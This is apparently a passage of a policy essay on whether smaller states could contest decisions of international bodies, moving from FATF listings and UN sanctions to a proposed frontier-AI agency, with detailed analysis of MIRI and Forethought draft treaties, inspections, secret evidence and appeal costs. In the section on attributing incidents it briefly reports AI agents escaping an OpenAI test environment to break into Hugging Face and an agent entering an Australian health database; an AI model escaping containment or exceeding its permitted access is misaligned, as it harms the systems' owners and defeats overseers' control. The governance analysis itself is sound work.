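The best-known estimate comes from Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold's IMF working paper "The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows" (2021). They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and used machine learning to choose which other influences on investment to control for. Capital inflows fell by 7.6 percent of GDP on average when a country was on the grey list. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3 percent of GDP or a little more.

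This is a very large effect for a list with no formal penalty, and it may be partly misleading. Countries with weak controls on money laundering often have other problems that frighten investors, and the estimate may not fully account for them. In a 2016 study of international bank payment records, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found that listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. A 2017 study by Olha Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro found no general effect of the earlier blacklist on bank flows. The effect probably varies a lot between countries, and a small economy whose few banks depend on one or two foreign partners is especially exposed.

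Listing also changes laws. Julia Morse found in a 2019 article that countries on FATF's list made terrorist financing a crime sooner than similar unlisted countries. She attributes this largely to pressure from banks and investors. Some of these laws were overdue, and FATF can reasonably say that the list works, but a government that passes a law because it fears banks will leave does not have much choice.

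### What a listed state can do

FATF has no appeal procedure. A state can dispute its grades before the regional body publishes them, and it can meet the FATF reviewers before the members vote on listing it. After that, even a government that thinks its listing unfair can only carry out the action plan, show inspectors the results and wait for the members to remove it from the list.

Pakistan, which is not a FATF member, had to do this while India, a hostile neighbour, was one of its reviewers. The United States and its allies nominated Pakistan for FATF's list in early 2018. According to news reports at the time, China and Gulf states resisted at first but gave way, and FATF listed Pakistan that June. India co-chaired the regional group that assessed Pakistan's progress, and Pakistan asked unsuccessfully for a different co-chair. In July 2021 India's foreign minister told party colleagues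 that his government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list. Pakistan left the list in October 2022, after completing 34 tasks.

Pakistan had real failings, including its tolerance of armed groups on the UN's terrorism list, so the case against it was not simply Indian politics. India also couldn't have put Pakistan on FATF's list alone, because FATF decides by consensus. That rule lets a state's friends block its listing. But removal also needs consensus, so a listed state's enemies can keep it there, much as a veto could keep sanctions on Libya.

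A listed state could perhaps follow Kadi's example and sue a body that acts on the list. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Venezuela, a non-member, could challenge EU sanctions that affected it, though Venezuela lost the case in 2023. Another state might try the same argument against the EU's money-laundering list, but winning would not change FATF's list or make a bank in New York reopen an account.

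Poorer countries have got more from changing the general rules. In October 2024 FATF agreed to prioritise reviews of its own members, high-income countries and countries with large financial sectors. It will normally not review the UN's least-developed countries unless they pose a significant risk, and it will give any it does review two years to improve instead of one. FATF expected this to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list. These countries had argued for years that listing them did a lot of harm and caught little dirty money. However, FATF's members can still reverse the changes.

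### The verdict on the five tests

A sanctioned state has almost no way to get the UN Security Council's decision reviewed. The UN Charter lets it take part in the Council's discussion of a dispute, without a vote, but no forum is required to hear its complaint afterwards. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gives a state a better hearing than the Council does before it decides, but none afterwards. Of the people and organisations on the Council's sanctions lists, only those on the al-Qaida and Islamic State list can get an independent review.

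FATF has by far the clearest standard, since a government can compare its laws with forty written recommendations. The Ombudsperson's test is vaguer but usable. The Security Council's standard, "threat to the peace", gives a state very little to argue with, and no judge has yet rejected the Council's view of what counts as one.

Both bodies largely fail the forum test. Libya's accusers voted on its sanctions, and India helped assess Pakistan. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but Security Council Report notes that members have almost never done so since 1960, and the rule has never covered sanctions. The Ombudsperson is much more independent, despite the weaknesses that led Kipfer Fasciati to resign.

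The Ombudsperson is also the most effective, because a recommendation to remove a name takes effect unless the Council's members act together to stop it. The Assembly's debates produce reasons but no remedy. FATF removes a state from its list for complying, rather than for showing that the listing was wrong.

None of these procedures is secure against a permanent member of the Council or a group of large FATF members. One veto would be enough to stop the Council from renewing the Ombudsperson's mandate. The best protection so far has been the Council's reliance on governments to enforce its sanctions. It needed European governments to freeze assets and African governments to turn away Libyan planes, and it made concessions when European judges and African leaders threatened to stop cooperating. A single small state can rarely make that threat, and doing so against FATF is even harder because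 thousands of private banks would have to join in.

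## Which decisions of a frontier AI agency would smaller states want to contest?

The UN Security Council and the Financial Action Task Force could coerce states long before anyone could ask for a review of their decisions. No international agency yet has the power to limit, inspect or halt development of the most advanced AI, known as frontier AI. States could therefore decide what recourse they want before they give an agency any power. As of late 2026, they still disagree about whether to create one.

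### Where governments stand

On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In it, 22 leaders ask UN members to explore creating an international body that would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. These are worrying levels of ability, such as being able to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The signatories include the leaders of smaller states such as Estonia, Iceland and Moldova and larger ones such as Germany, Canada and South Africa, but none from the Security Council's five permanent members.

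Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. But the leaders who proposed it did not ask for it to have the IAEA's power to report a state to the Security Council. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that their appeal does not create an agency, specify thresholds or make testing compulsory. Smaller states would have little to contest until governments gave such an institution stronger powers.

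The United States opposes going that far. Two days after the appeal, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports. In February the United States and Paraguay had cast the only votes against a UN scientific panel on AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The panel can only study and report, but an American diplomat said at the time that her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

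China takes the opposite position in public. Its ambassador told the Security Council that AI needed limits and close international cooperation, and accused some major powers of trying to keep their lead through monopoly. In July, China had founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with 28 other states. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed later that month. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

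Some governments are evidently keeping their options open. Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO, and its president also signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. Cameroon, another founder, wanted a say in the rules. Africtelegraph's *Le Cameroun rejoint la WAICO, nouvelle organisation mondiale de l'IA* (2026) reports that the country's communications minister said African countries must not passively receive standards made without them.

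On 24 November a UN General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. Reports differ on whether 42 or 47 states abstained. Brazil, India and China voted for the draft, which supports the scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI. Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the sponsors wanted to stop a few companies and states from monopolising AI, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The full Assembly is due to vote in December.

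Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next dialogue. The vote was not for or against an agency, but Zambia's objection would apply equally to one, since a government that cannot afford to send experts will struggle to use a seat or a right of appeal.

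The day before the vote, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to spend no more than a year developing a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

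At the Barbados summit where Guterres spoke, smaller states asked for their own AI capacity as well as protection. Prime Minister Mia Mottley, the host, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI systems (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The two requests could conflict, because an agency strong enough to control dangerous AI would probably need some control over the same chips.

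### What a foreign state could contest in June 2026

National governments and companies already make decisions about frontier AI that affect smaller states. In June 2026 a US government directive led Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to withdraw two models from all its users for 18 days. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the shutdown showed that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight.

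Suppose a foreign tax office had been using one of those models to check returns. It could have complained to Anthropic under its contract, asked its diplomats to raise the matter or looked for grounds to sue in an American court. It had no international body to appeal to, because none had made the decision. The International Court of Justice could have heard a case against the United States only if some treaty gave it jurisdiction.

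A complaint at the World Trade Organization would probably have failed too. Members' promises on services mainly protect foreign companies that want to sell in their markets, as Antigua's gambling companies did, and do much less for foreign customers who want to keep buying. The procedure would also have been too slow, because even in urgent cases a complainant has to allow 20 days for talks before it can ask for a panel, and the models were back after 18.

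The directive may have been a sensible response to a real danger, but foreign governments had no right to hear the reasons for it and could do little except wait or switch to another model.

A month later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more orderly way to make such decisions. TechCentral describes his proposal for an American testing body that AI companies would fund and the US government would back. Companies would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, a model from any country might have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Independent experts would hold a majority on the board, which would also include representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. If a foreign company's model failed the tests, its government would have no obvious way to contest the result.

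OpenAI has called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when safety work needs time to catch up (Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*). An agency would appeal to smaller states because other governments would share in decisions that Washington can now take alone. Whether a smaller state could contest those decisions would depend on the treaty.

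### What a wrong decision would cost

Two draft treaties are specific enough to show what such an agency might decide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted one for an International Superintelligence Agency. Superintelligence means AI that would far outperform people at almost everything. The other is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), in which the research organisation Forethought proposes that a group of democracies build the most advanced AI together in a project called "Intelsat for AGI", after an international satellite organisation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

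**Thresholds** determine which projects the agency controls. Both drafts set them in compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, because it is easier to measure in advance than capability. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Forethought's would require approval only above 10²⁷, which is a thousand times higher.

We can see what this means for a smaller state by applying both limits to Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025. A common estimate of a model's training compute is six times the number of its parameters, the adjustable values inside it, times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it learns from. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

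6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

MIRI's limit would therefore prohibit Switzerland from training a successor of the same size, while Forethought's would let it do so without permission. MIRI sets its limit so low because, as training methods improve, the same number of calculations will produce a more capable model in a few years. But if the limit is lower than safety requires, a country loses a public model in its own languages and depends more on foreign companies.

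A limit on capability would be closer to what people fear. It would also be harder to contest, because the result of a test depends on the questions, the tools available to the model and how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities. A government without its own testing laboratory could find it almost impossible to show that the agency was wrong.

The agency might also issue licences for training or releasing a model. If a licence arrived six months late, a small country's only AI developer might run out of money, while a large company could usually work on something else. The small country's government would therefore want to contest delays. It would also want to know whether the agency had approved a similar model elsewhere, and to challenge any difference in treatment.

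Inspections could expose a lot of information unrelated to AI. A small country may keep its hospital, tax and bank records in one or two data centres, perhaps next to the chips that inspectors want to see. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a university department could own that many. At typical efficiency, 16 of these chips would take about five years to reach the draft's limit on training. The low threshold is meant to stop people from hiding a large project in many small clusters, but it would also bring inspectors to places that pose little danger by themselves.

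**Attributing an incident** to a state may be the most damaging thing the agency could do without using force. In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation also recounts that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database of health statistics. Suppose agents next attack a bank through rented servers in Iceland. The agency might blame the developer, the person who started the agents, the company that owned the servers or Iceland's government. The evidence would probably be in the developer's records, which Iceland couldn't access. Under Forethought's draft, a country can lose its benefits for a cyberattack on a member, so Iceland would badly need a way to dispute a finding against it.

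An emergency halt would repeat the June withdrawal on a larger scale. If the agency wrongly shut down a model that a small country's hospitals relied on, doctors could miss diagnoses, and a ruling in the country's favour a year later could bring compensation but couldn't undo the harm to patients. The larger AI powers would be more likely to have their own models to fall back on.

The chips used for frontier AI also run weather forecasts and medical research. Under Forethought's draft, only members could buy an H100 or anything better, and members have to invest in the project. MIRI's draft presumes that the agency will refuse sales to states outside the treaty. Smaller states already depend on others' decisions about who can buy chips. The United States relaxed its chip restrictions on the United Arab Emirates after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline carried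 alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). An agency that applied written criteria would be better than a system in which states have to earn access through political support.

**Shares in the benefits** would need an arbiter as well. Forethought reserves 10 percent of the project's equity for countries in good standing, with half split equally and half by population. If the project paid out a total of $100 billion in a year and 180 countries qualified, Barbados would get about $28 million, nearly all of it from the equal half. That figure is easy to check if the project publishes its profits honestly. Forethought also promises these countries "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", but the draft gives no way to calculate that share.

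### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agency

MIRI's agency would have a conference of all members, a fifteen-member Executive Council and a technical staff under a Director-General. Each member would have one vote in the conference. The Security Council's five permanent members would also have permanent seats on the Executive Council, and the conference would elect the other ten members for two-year terms.

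The five permanent members would have no veto. With all fifteen members present, a decision would need eight votes, so the five would need three others to pass one, and ten smaller states could outvote them. In this respect the draft is much fairer to smaller states than the Security Council. But most member states would have no seat on the Executive Council at any given time, and the article on the agency's organs gives a state no right to attend when the Council discusses its case. The IAEA's model agreement does give states that right in a dispute about how the agreement applies.

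If waiting for the Executive Council would create a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the compute limits, the cluster size threshold, or the kinds of research that the treaty restricts. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The council would seek consensus for 24 hours, then vote if it failed to reach one. With a quorum of ten, six votes could make the change permanent.

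The thirty-day limit is useful because an emergency order lapses if nobody reviews it. But a month is long enough to ruin a training run, and the draft provides no compensation. The clause also does not rule out a second thirty-day order. The state can argue against the change, but the Executive Council that decides whether to keep it also appoints the Director-General.

In MIRI's proposed agency, a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a suspicious site, needs a majority of the Executive Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the models for the agency, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it within twelve hours. MIRI's rule better protects a small state against a frivolous request. But it also makes it harder for a small state to get a large one it suspects inspected, because the small state would have to find eight votes,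 whereas under the Convention the large state would have to find enough votes to block the inspection.

The dispute clause lets any member raise a concern about how the treaty is working, including possible cheating by another member. The two governments first try to resolve the concern within days. If they fail, the complaining state can take the matter to the Executive Council, which may ask the staff for evidence and then decide whether there has been a violation. The council can respond with measures ranging from extra monitoring to taking away AI hardware.

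This procedure is mostly for complaints by one state against another. A state that thinks the agency itself has made a mistake could try to raise this as a concern about how the treaty is working, but the complaint would go to the body that made or approved the decision. Unlike the civil-aviation treaty, MIRI's draft provides no appeal to the International Court of Justice.

"Protective actions" are the most drastic part of the draft. A member with credible evidence that any state or group is building superintelligence, or is about to, could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or attack its data centres. It would have to limit force to what was necessary and, except in emergencies, use it only as a last resort. It would also have to explain publicly what it was doing and what would make it stop. The Executive Council would review the action, and a member could complain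 under the dispute clause that another had misused this power.

All of that would probably come after the attack. Only a few states have the forces for such an operation, so a smaller state is much more likely to be the target than the attacker. The evidence behind the agency's findings would matter a great deal. Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, the day after the IAEA's finding against Iran, and a finding by an AI agency could have similar consequences even if the agency meant only to prompt negotiations.

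States outside MIRI's treaty would be worse off. They could be the target of protective actions and have trouble buying chips, but they would have no vote and no access to the dispute clause. MIRI argues that superintelligence would threaten everyone wherever it was built, so exempting non-members would defeat the treaty's purpose. That argument is consistent, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of states that have not joined it. An attack on a non-member would still have to be lawful under the UN Charter, though that state might have no court in which to challenge the attack's legality.

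### Forethought's project

Forethought's draft has nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to making advanced chips. Forethought admits this is unjust to most of the world's population but thinks a larger group may not be feasible.

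Votes are proportional to equity. The United States has 52 percent and the other eight founders have 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent goes to countries in good standing, and later investors can buy the remaining 23 percent. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Approving another country's training run and changing the compute threshold both appear to be ordinary decisions, since neither is on the draft's list of major decisions.

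Major decisions, which need two-thirds of the vote, include whether to release a model, whether to turn away a country that wants to join and whether a country is in good standing. The nine founders together hold 67 percent, so they could declare a country out of good standing even if every other state objected. That country would then lose its share of the profits and all AI-related trade. If restoring its status also took two-thirds, the United States alone could block the restoration, much as a single opponent can keep a country on the Financial Action Task Force's list.

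The American share of votes could exceed 52 percent. Companies can buy equity, but their shares carry no vote, and the draft does not specify whether those shares count towards the total number of votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. It could then take major decisions alone as well. Forethought's summary of the plan guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

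The founders would have another protection against the United States. Forethought suggests giving each of them access to switches that can shut down the project's data centres. No other country would have this access, even if its government relied on the project's models every day. A country that had not invested would also have no seat on the project's board, which would be open only to states with more than 1 percent of the investment.

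The draft has no procedure for appeals or disputes, so a country could not ask anyone outside the project to review a refusal to let it train a model, an accusation of cyberattack or the calculation of its profits. The draft also promises countries in good standing that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty, but provides no forum for a country that thinks someone has.

Forethought calls the note unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong, so this shouldn't be read as a considered rejection of appeals. But under the 1971 agreement that made the real Intelsat a permanent satellite organisation, a legal dispute between Intelsat and a member government could go to arbitration. Forethought could add a similar clause without changing who controls the project.

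### China's organisation, and who may appeal

The World AI Cooperation Organization has a signed agreement and a headquarters in Shanghai, so it is further along than either draft. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent organisation to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. The announcement mentions no power to license, inspect or halt AI projects, and no procedure for disputes. Africtelegraph reported in July that the budget and decision-making organs still had to be specified. Members may have little to fear from the organisation's decisions at first, but they would still have reason to ask how it will choose which countries get training and computing power, since China is its host and strongest member.

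At the conference where Xi Jinping announced the organisation, Guterres said that every nation needed "a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The table of proposals shows how far they go beyond giving every nation a seat.

| Decision | Who decides | Who may appeal | To whom | With what effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to limits (MIRI) | The Director-General for thirty days, then the Executive Council | No specific appeal | The Executive Council must approve any extension | The change applies at once |
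| Challenge inspection (MIRI) | A majority of the Executive Council | No specific appeal; members may raise a concern about the treaty's working | The Executive Council | No stated right to delay the inspection |
| Protective action (MIRI) | The member that takes it | Another member, but not a state outside the treaty | The Executive Council | Review, probably after the attack |
| Approval of a training run (Forethought) | A simple majority of votes, so the United States alone | No procedure in the draft | No forum in the draft | None stated |
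| Loss of good standing (Forethought) | Two-thirds of votes | No procedure in the draft | No forum in the draft | None stated |
| Help with AI from the World AI Cooperation Organization | Organs still unspecified in July 2026 | Not in the official announcement | Not in the official announcement | Not in the official announcement |
| The institution in the Finnish and Norwegian appeal | Left to negotiation | Left to negotiation | Left to negotiation | Left to negotiation |

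A smaller state might also want to contest a decision not to act. Most countries will never train a frontier model, and their greatest risk may be that the agency tolerates a dangerous one in a powerful member state. Under MIRI's draft, a member could complain about the other state and ask for an inspection, but would have no further recourse if the Executive Council refused. Forethought's draft gives a smaller state no way to demand that the project stop its own training. By contrast, members of the International Seabed Authority can challenge its omissions as well as its acts, and EU governments can sue an EU institution that unlawfully fails to act. With a similar right, Barbados could challenge in court an AI agency's failure to act on its own threshold, even if Barbados had no AI company to protect.

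## Could an appeal work when decisions are fast, secret and technical?

Estonia waited almost five years for the final ruling on its carbon limit. If an AI agency wrongly halted a model that a small country's hospitals used, most of the damage would come within weeks. The agency's evidence might also be secret, and few governments could repeat its tests. Arms-control treaties, national courts and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change have each tried to deal with at least one of these problems.

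### Who has to find the votes

Arms inspectors need to arrive before anyone can remove the evidence. *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the Chemical Weapons Convention's article on suspected breaches, lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border.

The convention's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 of the council's 41 members, so a member that abstains or misses the meeting helps the inspection go ahead. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

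The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty puts the burden on the accuser. At least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must vote for an inspection, so an abstention helps the accused (treaty text, CTBTO, 2023). The Council has 96 hours to decide, and the accused state has up to 72 hours to explain what happened. The accuser and the accused may join the discussion but not vote.

Part of the difference comes from how long the evidence lasts. Operators of a chemical plant might clean its equipment overnight, but an underground nuclear explosion can leave aftershocks and radioactive gases that inspectors can look for over several weeks.

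The chemical weapons rule therefore suits a small state that suspects a large one. An accused small state is better off under the test-ban rule, because it gets a hearing first and escapes inspection if at least 22 of the 51 members don't vote in favour.

Once an inspection is under way, the test-ban treaty shifts the burden to those who want to stop it. Inspectors send the Council a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all Council members votes to end it within 72 hours of receiving the report. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Council can consider making the accuser pay for an abusive inspection. The test-ban treaty also lets its Council suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or sit on the Council.

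Neither voting rule is known to have been used. The test-ban treaty is not in force because several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after a chemical attack in Douma. This suggests that powerful states may ignore even a procedure that strongly favours the accuser.

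For an AI agency, the chemical weapons rule seems reasonable for inspections, since an unnecessary visit usually does limited harm. A mistaken halt does more harm every day it lasts, so the agency should have to win a vote to keep one in force. MIRI's draft would require such a vote after thirty days for an emergency change to its limits. The test-ban treaty gives its council 96 hours to decide on an inspection, which suggests that an AI agency's council could vote much sooner than thirty days.

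### Checking a site without seeing everything

Both treaties let the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to the inspection, an arrangement known as managed access. The Chemical Weapons Convention's detailed rules allow the state to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The state can also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether particular substances are present, or let inspectors choose at random which rooms to enter.

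In a data centre that holds both AI chips and hospital records, the operator could cover the hospital's machines and let inspectors count the chips and measure their power use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), another MIRI proposal, would start by establishing whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Inspectors might be able to do that without reading patient files, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

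Under the test-ban treaty, a state that restricts inspectors' access must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way. It may not use the restrictions to hide a violation, and the inspectors' report describes how much access they got. The state has 48 hours to comment on the draft, and the Director-General must attach the state's comments to the report.

The main weakness of managed access is that an innocent state protecting a trade secret can look just like a guilty one hiding a training run. If inspectors cannot tell which it is, the agency may conclude, as the IAEA did, that it could not rule out a violation.

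Critics have also attacked such inspections as both too intrusive and too weak. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would endanger commercial secrets and still fail to catch cheats. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. A smaller state would find it much harder to get away with such exceptions.

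### Evidence the accused state cannot see

An AI agency would have its own secrets to protect, such as satellite images or the name of an informant inside a company. Some test results would be dangerous in themselves. If a model had explained how to make a pathogen more infectious, the agency could hardly send the full answer to every government that doubted the result.

British courts have used security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, since the late 1990s, at first in deportation cases involving national security. The judges hear the secret evidence without the person or their lawyers present. A special advocate sees the evidence, argues for more disclosure and challenges the government's case. But after reading the evidence, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with the person without permission. If a secret report places the person at a meeting on 3 May, for example,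 the advocate may be unable to ask them where they were that day.

In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that a detained person must know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. General assertions are not enough if the case depends decisively on secret evidence. In 2011 most special advocates told the British government that the system was inherently unfair, and they have long complained that they have no practical way to call expert witnesses.

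That gap would be especially serious in a dispute about AI, where the secret might be a technical test. A small state's advocate would need legal training and the help of a security-cleared evaluator. The state should also get a summary that identifies the model, the alleged capability, the date and the kind of evidence, so it can tell its advocate what to look for.

Someone would have to decide which lawyers get clearance, and a large power that supplied the intelligence might reject every lawyer the accused state trusted. The agency could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing a list of advocates with its members in advance. If a government still refused to show its evidence to the judges and a listed advocate, the agency should have to make its case without it.

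### Croatia's appeal against the experts

The Kyoto Protocol limited industrial countries' greenhouse-gas emissions from 2008 to 2012, and had a procedure for disputes over expert findings. Small teams of experts reviewed each country's figures. If a team found a problem, an enforcement branch of ten people serving in a personal capacity decided whether the country had complied. The branch could suspend a country from international carbon trading.

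The UN climate secretariat's paper *Procedural requirements and the scope and content of applicable law* (UNFCCC, 2011) sets out the accused country's rights. The country could see and comment on all the information the branch considered, with no exception for secrets. It could ask for a public hearing, bring its own experts and expect written reasons. Afterwards it had 45 days to appeal to the annual meeting of the protocol's members, but only on the ground that the branch had denied it due process. A three-quarters majority could override the decision and send the case back to the branch, but could not substitute its own decision.

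Croatia brought the first appeal. In 1990, the year against which the protocol measured most countries' cuts, Croatia was part of Yugoslavia and got much of its electricity from power plants in other republics, so its own emissions were unusually low. In 2006 the members of the UN climate convention, the protocol's parent treaty, let Croatia add 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to its 1990 figure of 31.7 million. The expert team did not accept this addition under the protocol. In November 2009 the enforcement branch agreed with the team and suspended Croatia from carbon trading.

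In UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010), Croatia complained that other countries, including Slovenia and Iceland, had received similar concessions. The enforcement branch had replied that it had no mandate to decide whether the review process treated countries equally. An appeal did not suspend the branch's decision, so Croatia stayed out of carbon trading while it waited for the annual meeting.

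The members discussed the appeal in December 2010 but did not finish, and asked the secretariat to explain how such an appeal should work. UNFCCC's *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision* (2011) records that Croatia withdrew the appeal in August 2011. Six weeks later, the secretariat published its explanation, writing that the rules could be read to exclude a case like Croatia's.

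Croatia then accepted the expert team's figures, and the branch readmitted it to carbon trading in February 2012, according to UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2012). The suspension had lasted more than two years. Croatia's limit was 95 percent of its base-year emissions for each of five years, so it lost about 16.6 million tonnes of allowances by giving up the 3.5 million tonne addition (3.5 million × 0.95 × 5).

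The dispute was mainly about whether a decision under one treaty counted under another, not about how to measure emissions. An appeal over a bad measurement would have been even harder, because an appeal could challenge only the procedure. The secretariat's paper defends this limit as a way to stop a political meeting from remaking technical decisions. That is a good reason not to let governments vote on science, but it doesn't explain why a second group of experts could not check the first group's work.

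Such a check might have been useful. In *The Desirability of Depoliticization*, Huggins (2015) found that the expert teams had taken on diplomatic work as well as technical review, which raised questions about how reliable and consistent the process was. She recommends limiting the teams to roles that match their expertise.

### Why a smaller state would need evaluators

Croatia at least had its own emissions statistics. A government that relies on a foreign company's model may have no technical information about it.

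Suppose the agency's rules prohibit any model that can break into more than 25 percent of comparable computer networks. In the agency's test, a model breaks into six of 20 networks, or 30 percent, and the agency orders a halt. With so few networks tested, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 52 percent, so the result is worrying but does not establish that the model is over the limit. A trained evaluator would notice this and would also ask whether the agency had given the model tools that ordinary users don't have.

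To repeat the test, the state would need the same version of the model, the test networks, the agency's settings, enough computing power and people with the skills to run it. Without these, it could only ask whether the agency had followed its own procedure. A procedural appeal like the one under the Kyoto Protocol could then leave the mistake uncorrected.

The largest powers would depend less on the agency. Scher and colleagues support independent efforts by the United States and China to verify compliance. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that many societies lack the resources, infrastructure or training even to benefit from the most advanced systems. One of the institutions they propose would widen access to AI, including for safety and governance.

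### What it would cost to continue during an appeal

An appeal against a decision of the civil-aviation council usually suspends that decision. The same rule would be hard to defend for an order to halt very dangerous AI.

Let p be the chance that the halt order is right, and D the daily harm if the model keeps running and the order is right. Let L be the state's daily loss if the model stops and the order is wrong. Continuing during the appeal is justified only if the expected harm is smaller than the expected loss:

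pD < (1 − p)L, which means p < L / (D + L)

Suppose the state loses $2 million a day and the possible harm is $1 billion a day. The limit is then 2 ÷ 1,002, or about 0.2 percent. The model should keep running only if the chance that the order is right is below one in 500. The answer changes a great deal if the possible harm is smaller:

| Possible harm per day (D) | State's loss per day (L) | Continue only if p is below |
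|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $2 million | 50 percent |
| $20 million | $2 million | 9.1 percent |
| $100 million | $2 million | 2.0 percent |
| $1 billion | $2 million | 0.2 percent |

An automatic suspension could therefore make sense for a dispute over paperwork or a modest risk. For a grave risk, the halt should normally stay in force, and the agency should protect the state in other ways, by consulting it beforehand, ruling quickly on its appeal and compensating it if the halt proves to be a mistake.

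At $2 million a day, a wrongful halt of 30 days would cost the agency $60 million. If the panel ruled after ten days, the cost would be $20 million, so the agency could save money by paying for a fast, well-staffed panel.

Compensation should not depend on proof that the agency was careless. Suppose it orders 100 such halts, each for 30 days, and each has a 1 percent chance of being right. On average, 99 would be wrong and would cost the affected states $5.94 billion, while the one correct halt would prevent $30 billion of harm. All 100 orders would be reasonable on these figures, so if compensation required fault, the 99 states with wrongful halts would get nothing, even though their losses came from a policy that protected everyone.

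The agency could also restrict the model's use instead of halting it entirely. Suppose that cutting the model off from the internet would reduce the possible harm to $10 million a day and preserve half its value to the state, or $1 million a day. Restricted use would then be better than a full halt if p were below 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 percent. Hospitals might keep a diagnostic tool running this way while the panel heard the appeal.

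The calculation assumes that harm and loss build up evenly, although an AI system might cause one irreversible disaster, or a company might lose its customers for good after a week. It measures deaths from a missed diagnosis in the same units as lost sales. It also ignores who bears the costs, and a small country could lose a large part of its income for the sake of people elsewhere.

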